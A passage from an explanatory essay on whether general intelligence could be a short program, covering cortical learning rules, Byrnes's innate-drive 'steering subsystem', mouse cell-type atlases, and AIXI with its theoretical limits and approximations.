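The most direct way to support cortical uniformity would be to identify the algorithm and run it. Hawkins has tried to do this since he founded Numenta in 2005. Numenta's earlier model learned sequences. In tests from 2016, it predicted taxi demand in New York about as accurately as a standard neural network of the time and adapted faster when the pattern changed.

Hawkins's current effort is the Thousand Brains Project, which began at Numenta and became a separate non-profit. Its open-source system, called Monty after Mountcastle, consists of copies of one learning module that stand in for cortical columns. Each module moves a small sensor over an object and records the touch or visual input at each location. In simulation, Monty learned 77 household objects, then recognised them and estimated which way they were facing. It needed fewer movements when several modules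 combined their estimates. These results support Hawkins's account of how columns could recognise objects, but the experiments did not test whether the same module could learn a language.

Predictive coding is an older and better-known candidate. In a 1999 model by Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard, each level of the cortex predicts the activity of the level below, and the lower level sends back only the errors. After training on photographs of natural scenes, the simulated neurons resembled those in the visual cortex. Some stopped responding when a line grew too long, as real neurons do. The model accounts well for early vision, but it was not a test of general intelligence.

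Other models use Hebbian learning, in which a synapse grows stronger when the neurons on either side of it are active together. In 2015 Peter Diehl and Matthew Cook used a version that depends on the exact timing of neural impulses. Their network read handwritten digits with 95 per cent accuracy, only slightly better than the simple linear classifier described earlier. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, O'Reilly (2026) argues that Hebbian rules can't train networks with many layers because each synapse responds only to local activity, with no information about whether a change would improve the network's predictions.

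O'Reilly thinks the cortex must do something close to backpropagation, the standard way to train artificial networks. Backpropagation adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to an error. Neuroscientists have long doubted that brains could do this because it seems to need a separate set of signals to carry the errors backwards.

In his solution, the same neurons carry a prediction and then the outcome, so the error is the change between the two. He assigns this job to the connections between the cortex and the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus. Many weak inputs from layer 6 of higher areas first produce a prediction in the pulvinar. Then a few strong inputs from layer 5 of a lower area, which fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds, replace the prediction with the outcome. The pulvinar sends both patterns back to the cortex, where two-way connections carry the difference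 from layer to layer.

A synapse could detect the change by comparing a fast average of recent activity with a slow one:

change in strength ∝ fast average − slow average

Suppose activity has been steady at 25 impulses a second and then doubles to 50 for a tenth of a second. If the fast average has a time constant of 50 milliseconds and the slow one 200, they reach about 47 and 35. The fast average minus the slow one is about +12, so the synapse strengthens. If activity instead falls from a steady 50 to 25 for the same time, the difference is about −12 and the synapse weakens. If activity stays constant at either rate, the averages are equal and the synapse doesn't change.

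Jang and colleagues tested this prediction in 2026 by stimulating pairs of connected neurons in a laboratory preparation, and O'Reilly reports the results. After ten repetitions, a rise from 25 to 50 impulses a second strengthened the synapse and a fall weakened it. A constant rate of 50 had no lasting effect, although a standard Hebbian rule would predict the most strengthening in that case because the neurons were most active. This is good evidence against the simplest Hebbian account, but it comes from one kind of preparation. It does not show that synapses in every area of the cortex follow this rule or that the pulvinar provides the training signal.

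O'Reilly also accepts that the cortex has at least one other way of learning. Some layer 5 output neurons can change within seconds, using a signal that arrives at their outermost branches. He sees this as a fast addition to slow, error-driven learning. So even on his account, a program for the cortex would need more than one learning rule, though each could be short.

He says his group's simulator, Axon, has learned "a wide range of challenging cognitively motivated tasks", but he gives no scores for them in the paper. An earlier model, from 2021, had a clearer result. It learned to predict what came next in short films of moving objects from 20 categories. Without labels, it came to group the objects by shape, much as people did when they judged the same images.

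O'Reilly bases his claim that the rule can scale to human-level intelligence on the success of ordinary backpropagation in large language models. His rule only approximates backpropagation, and nobody has yet used it to train a network of comparable size and ability.

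## Innate drives as a second store of complexity

Even a complete learning rule for the neocortex would not specify what an animal learns. Squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to win the respect of their colleagues, although squirrel and human cortical tissue is broadly similar. Some researchers attribute the difference to structures beneath the cortex, which they think are far more intricate in design than the cortex. If a general learner also needs that design, a program for general intelligence has to include it.

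### Learning and steering

Steven Byrnes sets out this view in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026. In his account, the brain's learning subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of its volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The genome supplies this subsystem's architecture and learning algorithms, but its adjustable parameters start out random, so its output is useless until experience improves it. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, makes up less than 10 per cent of the brain's volume and does not learn from scratch.

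Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to business logic, the programmers' term for code that spells out particular rules, such as which forms a company in Texas must attach to its tax return. An undernourished animal, for example, should feel hungry, find food more rewarding, become less fertile and feel less pain. No general principle of learning implies that list, so the genome has to specify each item.

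Some of these rules produce behaviour directly. For example, a mouse runs when a dark shape expands in the upper part of its view. The shape may be a diving bird, and a mouse that had to learn this response might not survive its first mistake. Other rules send rewards and error signals to the learning subsystem, which is how similar learning algorithms could produce both squirrels and people.

The mouse's escape circuit takes its input from the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain with fixed detectors for expanding dark shapes. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, the circuit can't take its input from there, because the genome cannot specify in advance which cortical neurons, if any, will respond to such a shape.

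### What the genome cannot point to

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that the same obstacle applies to almost every abstract concept. An engineer who wants an AI to value trees cannot, before training, write code that reads how many trees the AI believes exist, because nobody knows which parts of the network will represent them. Turner thinks the genome also cannot specify a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death, cheating on a partner or someone's high status. He infers that the genome hard-codes fairly simple machinery, such as reward circuits that respond to raw sensations, together with the layout and settings of the learning system.

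One reply is that a concept might form in the same place in everyone, so a fixed circuit could connect to it. Turner answers that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas yet still care about others. But many higher visual areas seem to keep their usual role in blind people, so this evidence is weaker than he needs. He is also unsure of the conclusion. In 2022 he lowered his estimate of the probability that the genome can access several such concepts to 3 per cent. He raised it to 30 per cent in 2024, after researchers found a way to confine chosen kinds of learning to chosen parts of an artificial network.

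If Turner is right, each innate rule must be fairly simple, but there could be many of them, and a thousand simple rules can take more space to write down than one complicated rule.

### From a smile to approval

People clearly do respond to abstractions such as approval. Byrnes's explanation relies on groups of neurons that he calls Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem. For approval, with cues chosen for illustration, the process could go like this:

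1. Fixed circuits in an infant's brainstem detect a face turned toward the child, a soft voice and a gentle touch. When these occur together, a particular group of cells in the hypothalamus fires and triggers a reward.
2. A Thought Assessor receives connections from many neurons in the cortex. Its output is a prediction of whether those hypothalamic cells are about to fire.
3. After each event, the connections change according to the error in the prediction.
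4. As the child grows, the cortex learns more abstract patterns, such as praise, good marks and a teacher's respect. Patterns that tend to come before smiles and kind voices gain strong connections to the assessor. Eventually a written "well done" can activate it with no face or voice present.
5. The assessor's output goes to the steering subsystem, which can then reward the thought of being approved of.

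A standard rule for the third step is:

change in strength ∝ (signal − prediction) × activity of the input

Suppose the signal is 1 when the hypothalamic cells fire, one cortical input is active before each firing, and each firing reduces the prediction error by a tenth. The prediction rises from 0 to 0.1 after one firing, 0.65 after ten and 0.88 after twenty.

The genome has to specify where the assessor is and which signal trains it. The child's experience determines which cortical neurons drive the assessor, so the genome doesn't have to locate the concept of approval. This avoids Turner's obstacle while keeping the innate machinery simple.

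Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who heads the research organisation Convergent Research, applied the same reasoning to fear in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A small dark object scuttling toward the body causes an innate flinch. An assessor that learns to predict the flinch can use the learned concept "spider" as an input, so a person also becomes frightened on hearing that there is a spider on their back.

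The model has a gap at the fourth step. When a written compliment arrives and no smile follows, the rule treats the prediction as an error and weakens the connection. For approval to stay rewarding in adults, the steering subsystem must sometimes use the assessor's output in place of its own cues. The genome would have to specify when, which would lengthen the description.

There is some evidence that simple cues can train more abstract detectors. In an essay for Asterisk, Marblestone cites a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that started with a detector for one object setting another in motion. It used these events to learn what hands look like, and then used hands to learn where people are looking, since people usually look at what they are handling.

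Marblestone also points to young songbirds, whose dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song of an older bird, so the reward depends on a learned memory. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre called the mushroom body. These findings make it plausible that brains use many specialised teaching signals, but Marblestone describes Byrnes's theory as "far from validated in its details".

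### Counting cell types

If the genome specifies many separate circuits in the steering subsystem, it needs a way to distinguish their neurons. Marblestone told Patel that this probably requires distinct cell types, each with its own chemical labels to guide the wiring. A learning subsystem could be built from fewer types, repeated many times.

Two large atlases of the mouse brain, both from 2023, allow a rough test. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, grouped about four million cells by which genes they use. They found 5,322 clusters, of which 5,205 were neurons. The main groups of neurons were:

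| Neurons in the mouse brain | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Cortex, hippocampus and olfactory areas, excitatory | 517 |
| Cortex, striatum and nearby areas, inhibitory | 1,051 |
| Hypothalamus and extended amygdala | 1,404 |
| Thalamus and epithalamus, excitatory | 148 |
| Midbrain and hindbrain, excitatory and neuromodulatory | 1,431 |
| Midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, inhibitory | 1,040 |

The groups overlap slightly. The hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain groups together have about 3,900 clusters, or three quarters of all neuronal clusters. However, these include some cells from the amygdala and cerebellum, which Byrnes assigns to the learning subsystem.

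In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result from 4.4 million cell nuclei. They found 4,998 clusters, 97 per cent of them neuronal. The midbrain had the most diversity, followed by the hypothalamus and the two main parts of the hindbrain.

The count exaggerates the contrast in one respect. Yao and colleagues found that clusters in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain differ from one another less than clusters in the cortex do, and slight variations take less space to describe than unrelated designs. They also found more clusters in a single cortical area than in many of the small nuclei below the cortex. The diversity below the cortex comes largely from the many different nuclei, as one would expect of a collection of separate circuits.

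The evidence from primates is more limited. *Schizophrenia-associated changes in neuronal subpopulations in the human midbrain* cites a human brain atlas in which "splatter neurons", an unusually varied group, were most abundant in the midbrain, thalamus and hindbrain. *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* notes great variety in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but covers only small parts of each.

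### Reward or reflex

In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, Chen and Macosko (2026) interpret the atlases as evidence for Byrnes's division. They argue that the number of cell types grows more slowly than the number of neurons in learning regions, because evolution enlarged those regions by copying the same units, but faster in steering regions, because each new innate behaviour needs its own circuit. They describe the steering subsystem as the animal's reward function, citing experiments in which researchers caused thirst, itch or nausea in rodents by stimulating particular groups of cells.

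The preprint isn't independent support for Byrnes. Its acknowledgements credit him with inspiring the concept and helping with the writing, and also thank Marblestone. Macosko led the work on one of the atlases, so the preprint's main new contribution is its interpretation.

Cell counts cannot settle how complex the innate drives are, as one of the preprint's examples shows. Swallowing requires a brainstem circuit to activate dozens of muscles in sequence while accounting for breathing and the contents of the mouth. That circuit may need many specialised cells, but swallowing is a reflex and need not teach the cortex anything. Nobody knows what share of the 3,900 clusters supplies rewards and what share runs the body.

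### Marblestone's loss functions

A loss function is a formula that scores how badly a system performs, and training adjusts the system to lower the score. AI engineers usually choose simple loss functions. A language model's loss, for instance, depends on how much probability the model assigned to the next piece of text.

Marblestone said in 2025 that the field had neglected this part of the design. His hunch is that the brain evolved many loss functions for its different areas, and that these switch on at different stages of development and together form a curriculum. An infant might first find faces rewarding, then following an adult's gaze, and then copying what the adult does, with each stage supplying experience for the next. On this view, much of the evolved information about how to raise a competent animal is in the choice and order of these loss functions.

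Marblestone co-wrote Gary Marcus's 2014 argument against a single cortical circuit. He now treats the cortex as a fairly uniform learner and puts much more of the brain's specialised design in its training signals. He stresses that he does not know whether this is right, and wants a complete map of the mouse brain to find out.

Patel suggested that such a design could still be short. If each reward function is a line of Python, he said, a thousand of them take up little space, and Marblestone agreed. A thousand such lines would come to about 40 kilobytes.

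The atlases suggest that the whole steering subsystem could take more. Suppose each of the 3,900 types connects to 50 others. It takes about 12 bits to pick out one type among 5,205, and another 8 to record the strength of the connection:

3,900 types × 50 connections × 20 bits = 3.9 × 10^6 bits, or about 490 kilobytes

That is nearly seven times the 73 kilobytes in the earlier illustration for a uniform cortex, or about 12,000 lines of code. The 50 connections are a guess, and the total includes circuits for swallowing and breathing. A program of that size would still fit easily in the genome, but a search limited to programs of a few thousand lines would miss it.

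### What an engineer could leave out

An AGI would not need every human drive, so the relevant length is:

K(general learner) ≤ K(learning subsystem) + K(drives it needs) + c

Byrnes thinks the list of necessary drives is probably short. It includes curiosity, because nothing else would lead a system with no knowledge to explore. AI researchers ran into this problem with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. Programs that learned only from the score made almost no progress, and later ones did much better with an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

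Byrnes doubts that curiosity is enough, since a purely curious system might study the shapes of clouds forever. He would add a drive to pay attention to people, language or technology, which might need only a rough detector for human speech. Both drives might be needed only early in training, because a capable system can learn that seeking information is useful. He also thinks the system may need signals that help to set up the learning subsystem, and that there may be other necessary ingredients he has not thought of.

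Byrnes counts hunger, disgust, sympathy, guilt and the desire for status among the drives that an engineer could leave out. His evidence is that people with very different social instincts are all generally intelligent. High-functioning sociopaths, for example, can master science and carry out elaborate plans. This worries him, because engineers in a hurry would have little reason to work out how sympathy is built.

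The human cases support a weaker conclusion than he draws. He grants that sociopaths have some social instincts, and they also grow up among people who talk to them and teach them. He also cites patient SM, who lacks an amygdala and most negative social emotions, but in his own model he places the amygdala in the learning subsystem. Even if people can do without any one drive, they may not be able to do without all of them at once, because one may make up for the loss of another.

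Direct evidence would have to come from a learner with only a few simple drives. An engineer could give two copies of the same learning algorithm a simulated body and a childhood among people. The engineer would reward one copy only for accurate prediction and novelty, and the other also for satisfying a large set of human-like drives. Both copies would then attempt unfamiliar problems for the same new reward, so that a difference in scores could not simply reflect different goals. Human text would be a poor substitute for the childhood, because the people who wrote it had these drives and wrote about what the drives made interesting.

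If the simpler copy did equally well, the extra drives mainly set human goals, and the program could omit them. If it stopped improving at a much lower level however long it trained, some of those drives would belong in the description of general intelligence. It might also reach the same level, but only after a hundred times as much experience. That result would be compatible with Marblestone's case, which is largely about how people learn so much from so little data. An engineer with enough data could then use the shorter program.

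## Mathematical definitions of an ideal agent

In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter (2000) assumed that a learner receives rewards from outside, as numbers, which let him set aside the question of which drives it needs. He asked how the best possible agent would act if it had unlimited computation and knew nothing about its surroundings except that some program could generate them. The result was AIXI, which combines a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 with the standard rule of decision theory, which is to choose the action with the highest expected reward.

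### Predicting with every program at once

Solomonoff's method predicts the next digit of a binary sequence from the digits so far. It considers every program whose output begins with those digits. It gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. A program ten bits longer than another therefore gets about a thousandth as much weight. The probability that the next digit is 0 is the share of the total weight belonging to programs that output 0 next.

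Suppose only three programs existed, with lengths chosen for illustration, and the first six digits were 010101:

| Program | Length | Share of weight at the start | Share after 010101 | Next digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 forever | 8 bits | 76% | 94% | 0 |
| Repeat 0110 forever | 10 bits | 19% | 0% | – |
| Print 01 three times, then 1s forever | 12 bits | 5% | 6% | 1 |

"Repeat 0110" gets the third digit wrong, so it is ruled out. "Repeat 01" has 16 times the weight of the longest program, so the method gives a 94 per cent chance that the next digit is 0. If the next digit is 1, "repeat 01" is ruled out too and the longest program has all the weight.

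When the method considers every possible program, it makes few mistakes on any sequence that a short program can generate. Suppose a program of K bits generates the sequence. That program is never eliminated, so the surviving weight never falls below its weight, 2^(−K). The total weight starts at no more than 1, provided that no complete program in the language is the beginning of another. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the surviving weight, because the method guesses with the weighted majority. The weight can halve at most K times before it reaches 2^(−K), so the method makes at most K mistakes, no matter how long the sequence is.

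A similar bound holds when the environment is partly random. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) show in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* that the total squared error in the predicted probabilities over all time is at most K ln 2, which is about 693 for an environment with a 1,000-bit description.

Teaching the agent lowers the bound. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, explains that if the agent first receives background knowledge z, the relevant length is roughly the conditional complexity K(environment | z). This puts Turing's idea of educating a child machine in mathematical form. Hutter adds that a teacher could supply special-purpose algorithms in the first lesson, but that it would then be cheating to call the agent free of them. The division between the program and its education is therefore partly a matter of convention.

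### From prediction to action

In each cycle, an agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. It can use the same weights to compare actions.

Suppose two programs remain, the first with 16/17 of the weight and the second with 1/17. Pressing the left button gives a reward of 0.1 under both programs. Pressing the right button gives no reward under the first program and a reward of 1 under the second. If the agent has only one press remaining, its expected reward is 0.1 for the left button and 1/17, or about 0.06, for the right button, so it presses the left button.

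With ten presses left, always pressing left earns 1. Trying the right button once earns 10 in total if the second program is correct, because the agent can then keep pressing right. Otherwise it earns 0.9 from the nine remaining presses. The expected total is:

10 × 1/17 + 0.9 × 16/17 ≈ 1.44

The agent therefore tries the right button. Byrnes listed curiosity among the drives an engineer would have to supply, but this agent explores without a curiosity drive because its calculation includes the value of what it might find out.

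AIXI does the same with every program and every possible future up to some horizon:

aₜ* = arg max(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₜ₊ₘ) = o₁r₁…oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| aₜ, oₜ, rₜ | The action, observation and reward in cycle t |
| aₜ* | The action that AIXI takes |
| m | The number of further cycles the agent looks ahead |
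| q | A program that might be the environment |
| ℓ(q) | The length of q in bits |
| U(q, a₁…aₜ₊ₘ) | The output of the reference machine when it runs q on the agent's actions |
| Σ(oₜrₜ) | A sum over every observation and reward that could follow |
| max(aₜ₊ₘ) | The value of the best action in cycle t+m |
| arg max(aₜ) | The action that gives the highest value, rather than the value itself |

The equation is easiest to read from right to left. It first adds up the weights of all the programs that agree with the past and would produce one possible future, then multiplies the total by the rewards in that future. It then works backwards from the last cycle to the present, averaging over what the environment might do and choosing the best action at each step.

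### A score for intelligence

Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used the same ingredients to measure intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected definitions by psychologists and condensed them into one, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then wrote this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

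Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight, as in Solomonoff's method.

Legg and Hutter tried the formula on several agents. An agent that acts at random scores low, and the chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low because it can only play chess. An agent that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation outscores Deep Blue, and its score rises further if it remembers more of the past or looks two steps ahead. AIXI gets the highest possible score. However, Legg and Hutter derived the measure from AIXI's equations, so this score is not independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent.

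The weighting also makes the score depend almost entirely on very simple environments, because one that takes 1,000 bits to describe counts 2^990 times less than one that takes ten. Human strengths lie mostly in complicated environments, and Legg and Hutter themselves wonder whether a person would score much higher than some machine learning programs.

### What a short definition can prove

Hutter argued in 2003 that, "from a theoretical point of view", intelligence can be condensed into a few formulas, because AIXI is simple and seems to meet every need. He wrote that many AI researchers believed intelligence was too complicated for this. His argument is attractive because Minsky's many methods all serve some goal. If one equation captures what they achieve together, they might all be approximations to a single thing.

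But a short definition of the best behaviour is different from a short method of achieving it. Perfect chess also has a short definition, yet strong chess programs have needed either much more code or large amounts of learned content. Hutter partly accepted this, and thought a practical agent should start with special-purpose algorithms, probably many, to reduce computation.

Hutter also described a way intelligence could turn out to be complicated. Mathematicians have defined a number, Ω, whose first n binary digits would be enough to work out which programs of up to n bits ever stop. The time needed to find those digits has no computable limit. Hutter suggested that evolution, with its enormous amount of computation, might have stored something similar in our genes. Nobody could then derive an efficient intelligent program from a simple formula, because the formula would lack that information.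 He gave no evidence that this had happened, and the length of the genome would still limit how much evolution could have stored.

### AIXItl, a version that a computer can run

No computer can run AIXI. Computing the weights requires determining which programs' output matches the past observations. A program that has printed nothing so far may be about to print the right digit or may run forever without printing anything, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which. Planning is another obstacle, because even with only two actions and two possible responses per cycle, looking 100 cycles ahead means comparing 4^100 futures, or about 10^60.

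Hutter therefore designed AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. Each program must propose an action and claim how much reward it will earn. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It generates every string of l_P bits and keeps those that are valid proofs that some program never overstates its reward.
2. It discards the programs longer than l bits.
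3. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program for up to t steps.
4. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest claim.

The time per cycle is of the order of t × 2^l steps. Suppose l is 100 bits, which is less than 13 typed characters, and t is a billion steps:

10^9 × 2^100 ≈ 1.3 × 10^39 steps

A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would need about 40 trillion years for one action, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Each extra bit doubles the time. Checking the proofs beforehand takes on the order of l_P² × 2^l_P steps, which is about 10^307 for proofs of only 1,000 bits.

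Yet AIXItl is a short program. It needs a universal computer, a proof checker and a loop, and people have written proof checkers in a few hundred lines. Only the three limits grow, and writing down an l of a billion bits, a t of 10^18 steps and an l_P of 10^12 bits takes about 130 bits in total. So if any program within those limits had human-level intelligence and could justify its actions with proofs, AIXItl would do at least as well by Hutter's measure, which compares the rewards that programs can prove they will earn.

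AIXItl would come close to settling the compact-algorithm thesis if "an adequate computer" could be arbitrarily large. The main gap would be the proof requirement, because, as Hutter acknowledges, some programs might act well without there being a reasonably short proof that they do. But the dispute is over whether a short program could be generally intelligent on a computer that somebody could build, and AIXItl is no evidence that one could.

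### When the choice of computer ruins the agent

Hutter had hoped to prove that AIXI is the best possible agent, but acting is riskier than predicting. In one of his examples, the agent's first choice is between two actions. One sends it to heaven, where every later reward is 1, and the other sends it to hell, where every later reward is 0. In a second environment, the two actions have the opposite effects. An agent that does not know which environment it is in cannot do well in both, so no agent can be close to the best in every environment.

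AIXI's supporters relied on weaker guarantees, such as Pareto optimality. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent earns at least as much reward in every environment and more in some. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that every agent is Pareto optimal. For any choice an agent makes, some environment rewards that choice and punishes all others, so no agent that chooses differently can match it in every environment.

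Changing the reference machine adds at most a fixed number of prediction mistakes, by the invariance theorem. Leike and Hutter proved that no such limit holds for agents, using what they called a dogmatic prior. For any computable way of behaving, such as always doing nothing, one can build a universal machine that gives a huge weight to a particular environment. This environment behaves like Solomonoff's ordinary mixture of programs as long as the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever after any other action.

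Suppose this environment has 99 per cent of the weight, the ordinary mixture has 1 per cent, and rewards are scaled so that the value of any plan lies between 0 and 1. An agent that disobeys can expect at most 0.01, so it will keep doing nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01 from that. Experience never changes the weights or corrects the mistake, because the two hypotheses make identical predictions until the agent disobeys.

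With a machine of this kind, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value on Legg and Hutter's measure. If the same machine is used to define the measure instead, doing nothing scores close to the highest possible value. Leike and Hutter also describe an agent that earns a reward for each digit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep it following a policy that gets only a third of the digits right, fewer than it would get by tossing a coin.

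Requiring short interpreters does not fully exclude such machines. In the example, an interpreter of only about seven bits is enough to run the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one. An interpreter that runs the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one must describe the enforced policy, but "do nothing" has a very short description. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also gives a prior that prevents AIXItl from taking any action.

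Leike and Hutter call their bad machines unnatural, and someone using an ordinary programming language would probably not build one by accident. But they know of no general definition of a natural machine, and cite Müller's failed attempt to find one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) criticizes the preference for simplicity itself. It welcomes Legg and Hutter's effort to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects their use of Occam's razor to justify the weights on those environments.

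More exploration can partly solve this problem. Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp whose average performance eventually approaches the best possible, whichever reference machine it uses. To achieve this, it has to take actions that it calculates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

Hutter gives the example of a robot that works perfectly until its battery runs out, and so has too little time to learn that it should recharge. He concludes that the robot needs some built-in abilities, which "may not be that rudimentary at all". AIXI's equation does not include these abilities, so it is shorter than a complete design for a robot. That design would also need the equivalent of at least some of the innate drives and reflexes in Byrnes's steering subsystem.

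### Legg's theorem

AIXI's prediction method is uncomputable. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves that no computable method is both nearly as general and just as simple. This holds even for predictors with unlimited time and data.

He counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if, from some point on, it makes no more mistakes. His theorem is that any computable predictor p that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more:

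K(p) ≥ n − c

Here c is a constant that does not depend on n or p. The proof constructs a sequence on which the predictor p is always wrong. The first digit is the opposite of p's guess before any digits have appeared, and each later digit is the opposite of p's guess after seeing all the earlier ones.

For example, a predictor that guesses 0 first and then always repeats the last digit it saw gets every digit of the sequence 101010… wrong, even though the sequence is easy to continue.

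Generating such a sequence requires only the predictor's own program and a few instructions to reverse its guesses, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c. If p can learn every sequence up to complexity n, the one that defeats it must be more complex than n. So K(p) + c must be greater than n, which is the theorem. For instance, a predictor of 10,000 lines fails on some sequence whose program is at most slightly longer than its own. Random guessing does not help much, because the predictor does no better than chance on a sequence that always continues with the digit it is less likely to guess.

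Legg also showed that a predictor of about n bits is enough. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and predicts with one that matches the digits so far. To determine how many programs to wait for, it must contain the number of them that print forever. The extra length stores this number, which takes up to about n bits and which no short program can compute.

AIXItl's length grows only with the logarithm of its limits, but this does not make it a counterexample. To handle every sequence of complexity up to n, its time limit t would have to be long enough for the slowest n-bit programs, and a number that large generally has no description much shorter than n bits.

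Legg also proved that, beyond some value of n, nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns all sequences up to complexity n. He puts this value at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of machine and logic. He inferred that work on very general predictors would have to become mainly experimental, which counts against the hope of deriving a powerful general learner on paper.

### How much universality the world requires

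The theorem rules out only a short predictor that can learn every simple sequence, including those that take an extremely long time to compute. Legg's paper also shows that one short, fixed predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the nth digit in fewer than 2^n steps, once n is large enough. After seeing n digits, this predictor runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and predicts the next digit using the first program whose output matches the digits seen so far.

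Ordinary processes stay well within this limit. A weather simulation takes about as long to compute the thousandth hour as the tenth, whereas the limit doubles with every digit. Legg could have used a function that grows even faster than 2^n. The sequences that require a complex predictor are practically impossible for anyone to compute, so there is no reason to think that people or animals have ever needed to predict one.

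This short predictor is no more practical than AIXItl. After 100 digits it needs up to 2^202 steps, or about 6 × 10^60. Legg notes that his argument also applies when complexity includes computing time, because reversing a guess takes almost no computation once the guess exists. Every predictor that is feasible to run will therefore fail on some sequence that takes about as much computation to produce as the predictor takes to run.

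Encryption depends on similar sequences. A standard cipher can stretch a secret 256-bit key into millions of digits almost instantly. Its program would fit in a few kilobytes, yet nobody knows a practical way to predict the digits without the key. Nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. The compact-algorithm thesis requires only a short program that can learn the kinds of pattern that people can learn. Legg's theorem leaves open whether such a program exists.

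### No free lunch and the iron law

A related objection comes from the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert proved for learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, for search in 1997. Every method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems. The proof is simple for binary sequences. If all sequences are equally likely, half of those that begin with any given digits continue with 0 and half with 1, so every method is right half the time, including one that always predicts the opposite of the obvious pattern.

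John Tooby, one of the founders of evolutionary psychology, reached a similar conclusion from studying the mind. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2015) wrote that "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others". He argued that no master algorithm for general intelligence can therefore exist. Evolution instead combined many "idiot savants", each brilliant in one area, such as contagion, facial expressions or the way objects move. Adding more of them extends the range of problems the collection can handle, though never to all problems.

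The usual reply is that the real world is not a random draw from all possible worlds. Most sequences have no short description, so an average over all sequences is almost entirely an average over noise. A learner that does well on structured sequences and badly on noise would lose very little in the real world, where falling objects, seasons and grammar follow patterns. In 2023 Micah Goldblum and colleagues reported some evidence that different kinds of real data share structure. They found that neural networks designed for images could also compress data from unrelated subjects, and that even untrained language models tend to generate simple sequences.

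This is a better reply to the theorem than to Tooby, who agrees that the universe is full of structure. He argues that evolution had to develop a different shortcut for each kind of structure. He also says the brain must select which specialized mechanism to use for each problem, since pooling them badly would combine their errors.

Solomonoff's method suggests a simple way to combine specialists. Suppose 1,000 specialists each predict a sequence and one of them is always right. If they start with equal weights and each is dropped after its first mistake, following the majority leads to at most log₂ 1,000, or about ten, mistakes. This rule takes a few lines of code. A system can therefore be good at one kind of sequence without being bad at another, apart from a short period when it is finding out which kind it faces. However, the rule applies only to prediction, and Tooby's specialists must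 also share information and control one body.

Tooby's specialists, like Minsky's many methods, make the program long only if they are innate. A thousand specialists of a hundred lines each would take 100,000 lines. Tooby presents evolved specialists as a fact about the brain, but the iron law does not rule out that learning could produce them.

### Approximations people have built

To turn AIXI into a working program, researchers have to replace the set of all programs with something smaller. Veness and colleagues used context tree weighting, which combines every tree-shaped rule for predicting the next bit from at most the last D bits, with more weight on smaller trees. When D is 7, there are about 4 × 10^22 such trees, but they share so many branches that the computer can update the exact mixture by changing only eight nodes per bit.

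The program plans by sampling possible futures instead of examining all of them, and it concentrates on actions that have looked promising. This is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which has also helped computers play Go.

The resulting agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned from experience, without being told the rules, to play several small games, including tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit. On most of them it came close to the best possible score. In a version of Pac-Man where it could see only part of the maze, it learned to find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill, which makes the ghosts harmless.

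A shorter account, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), says that the method can largely preserve AIXI's generality. This is generous, because context trees can represent any pattern that depends on a limited stretch of recent bits, but many patterns with very short programs, such as the digits of pi, do not depend only on recent bits. The games were a poor test of general intelligence, though they did test well whether one agent could learn different small tasks.

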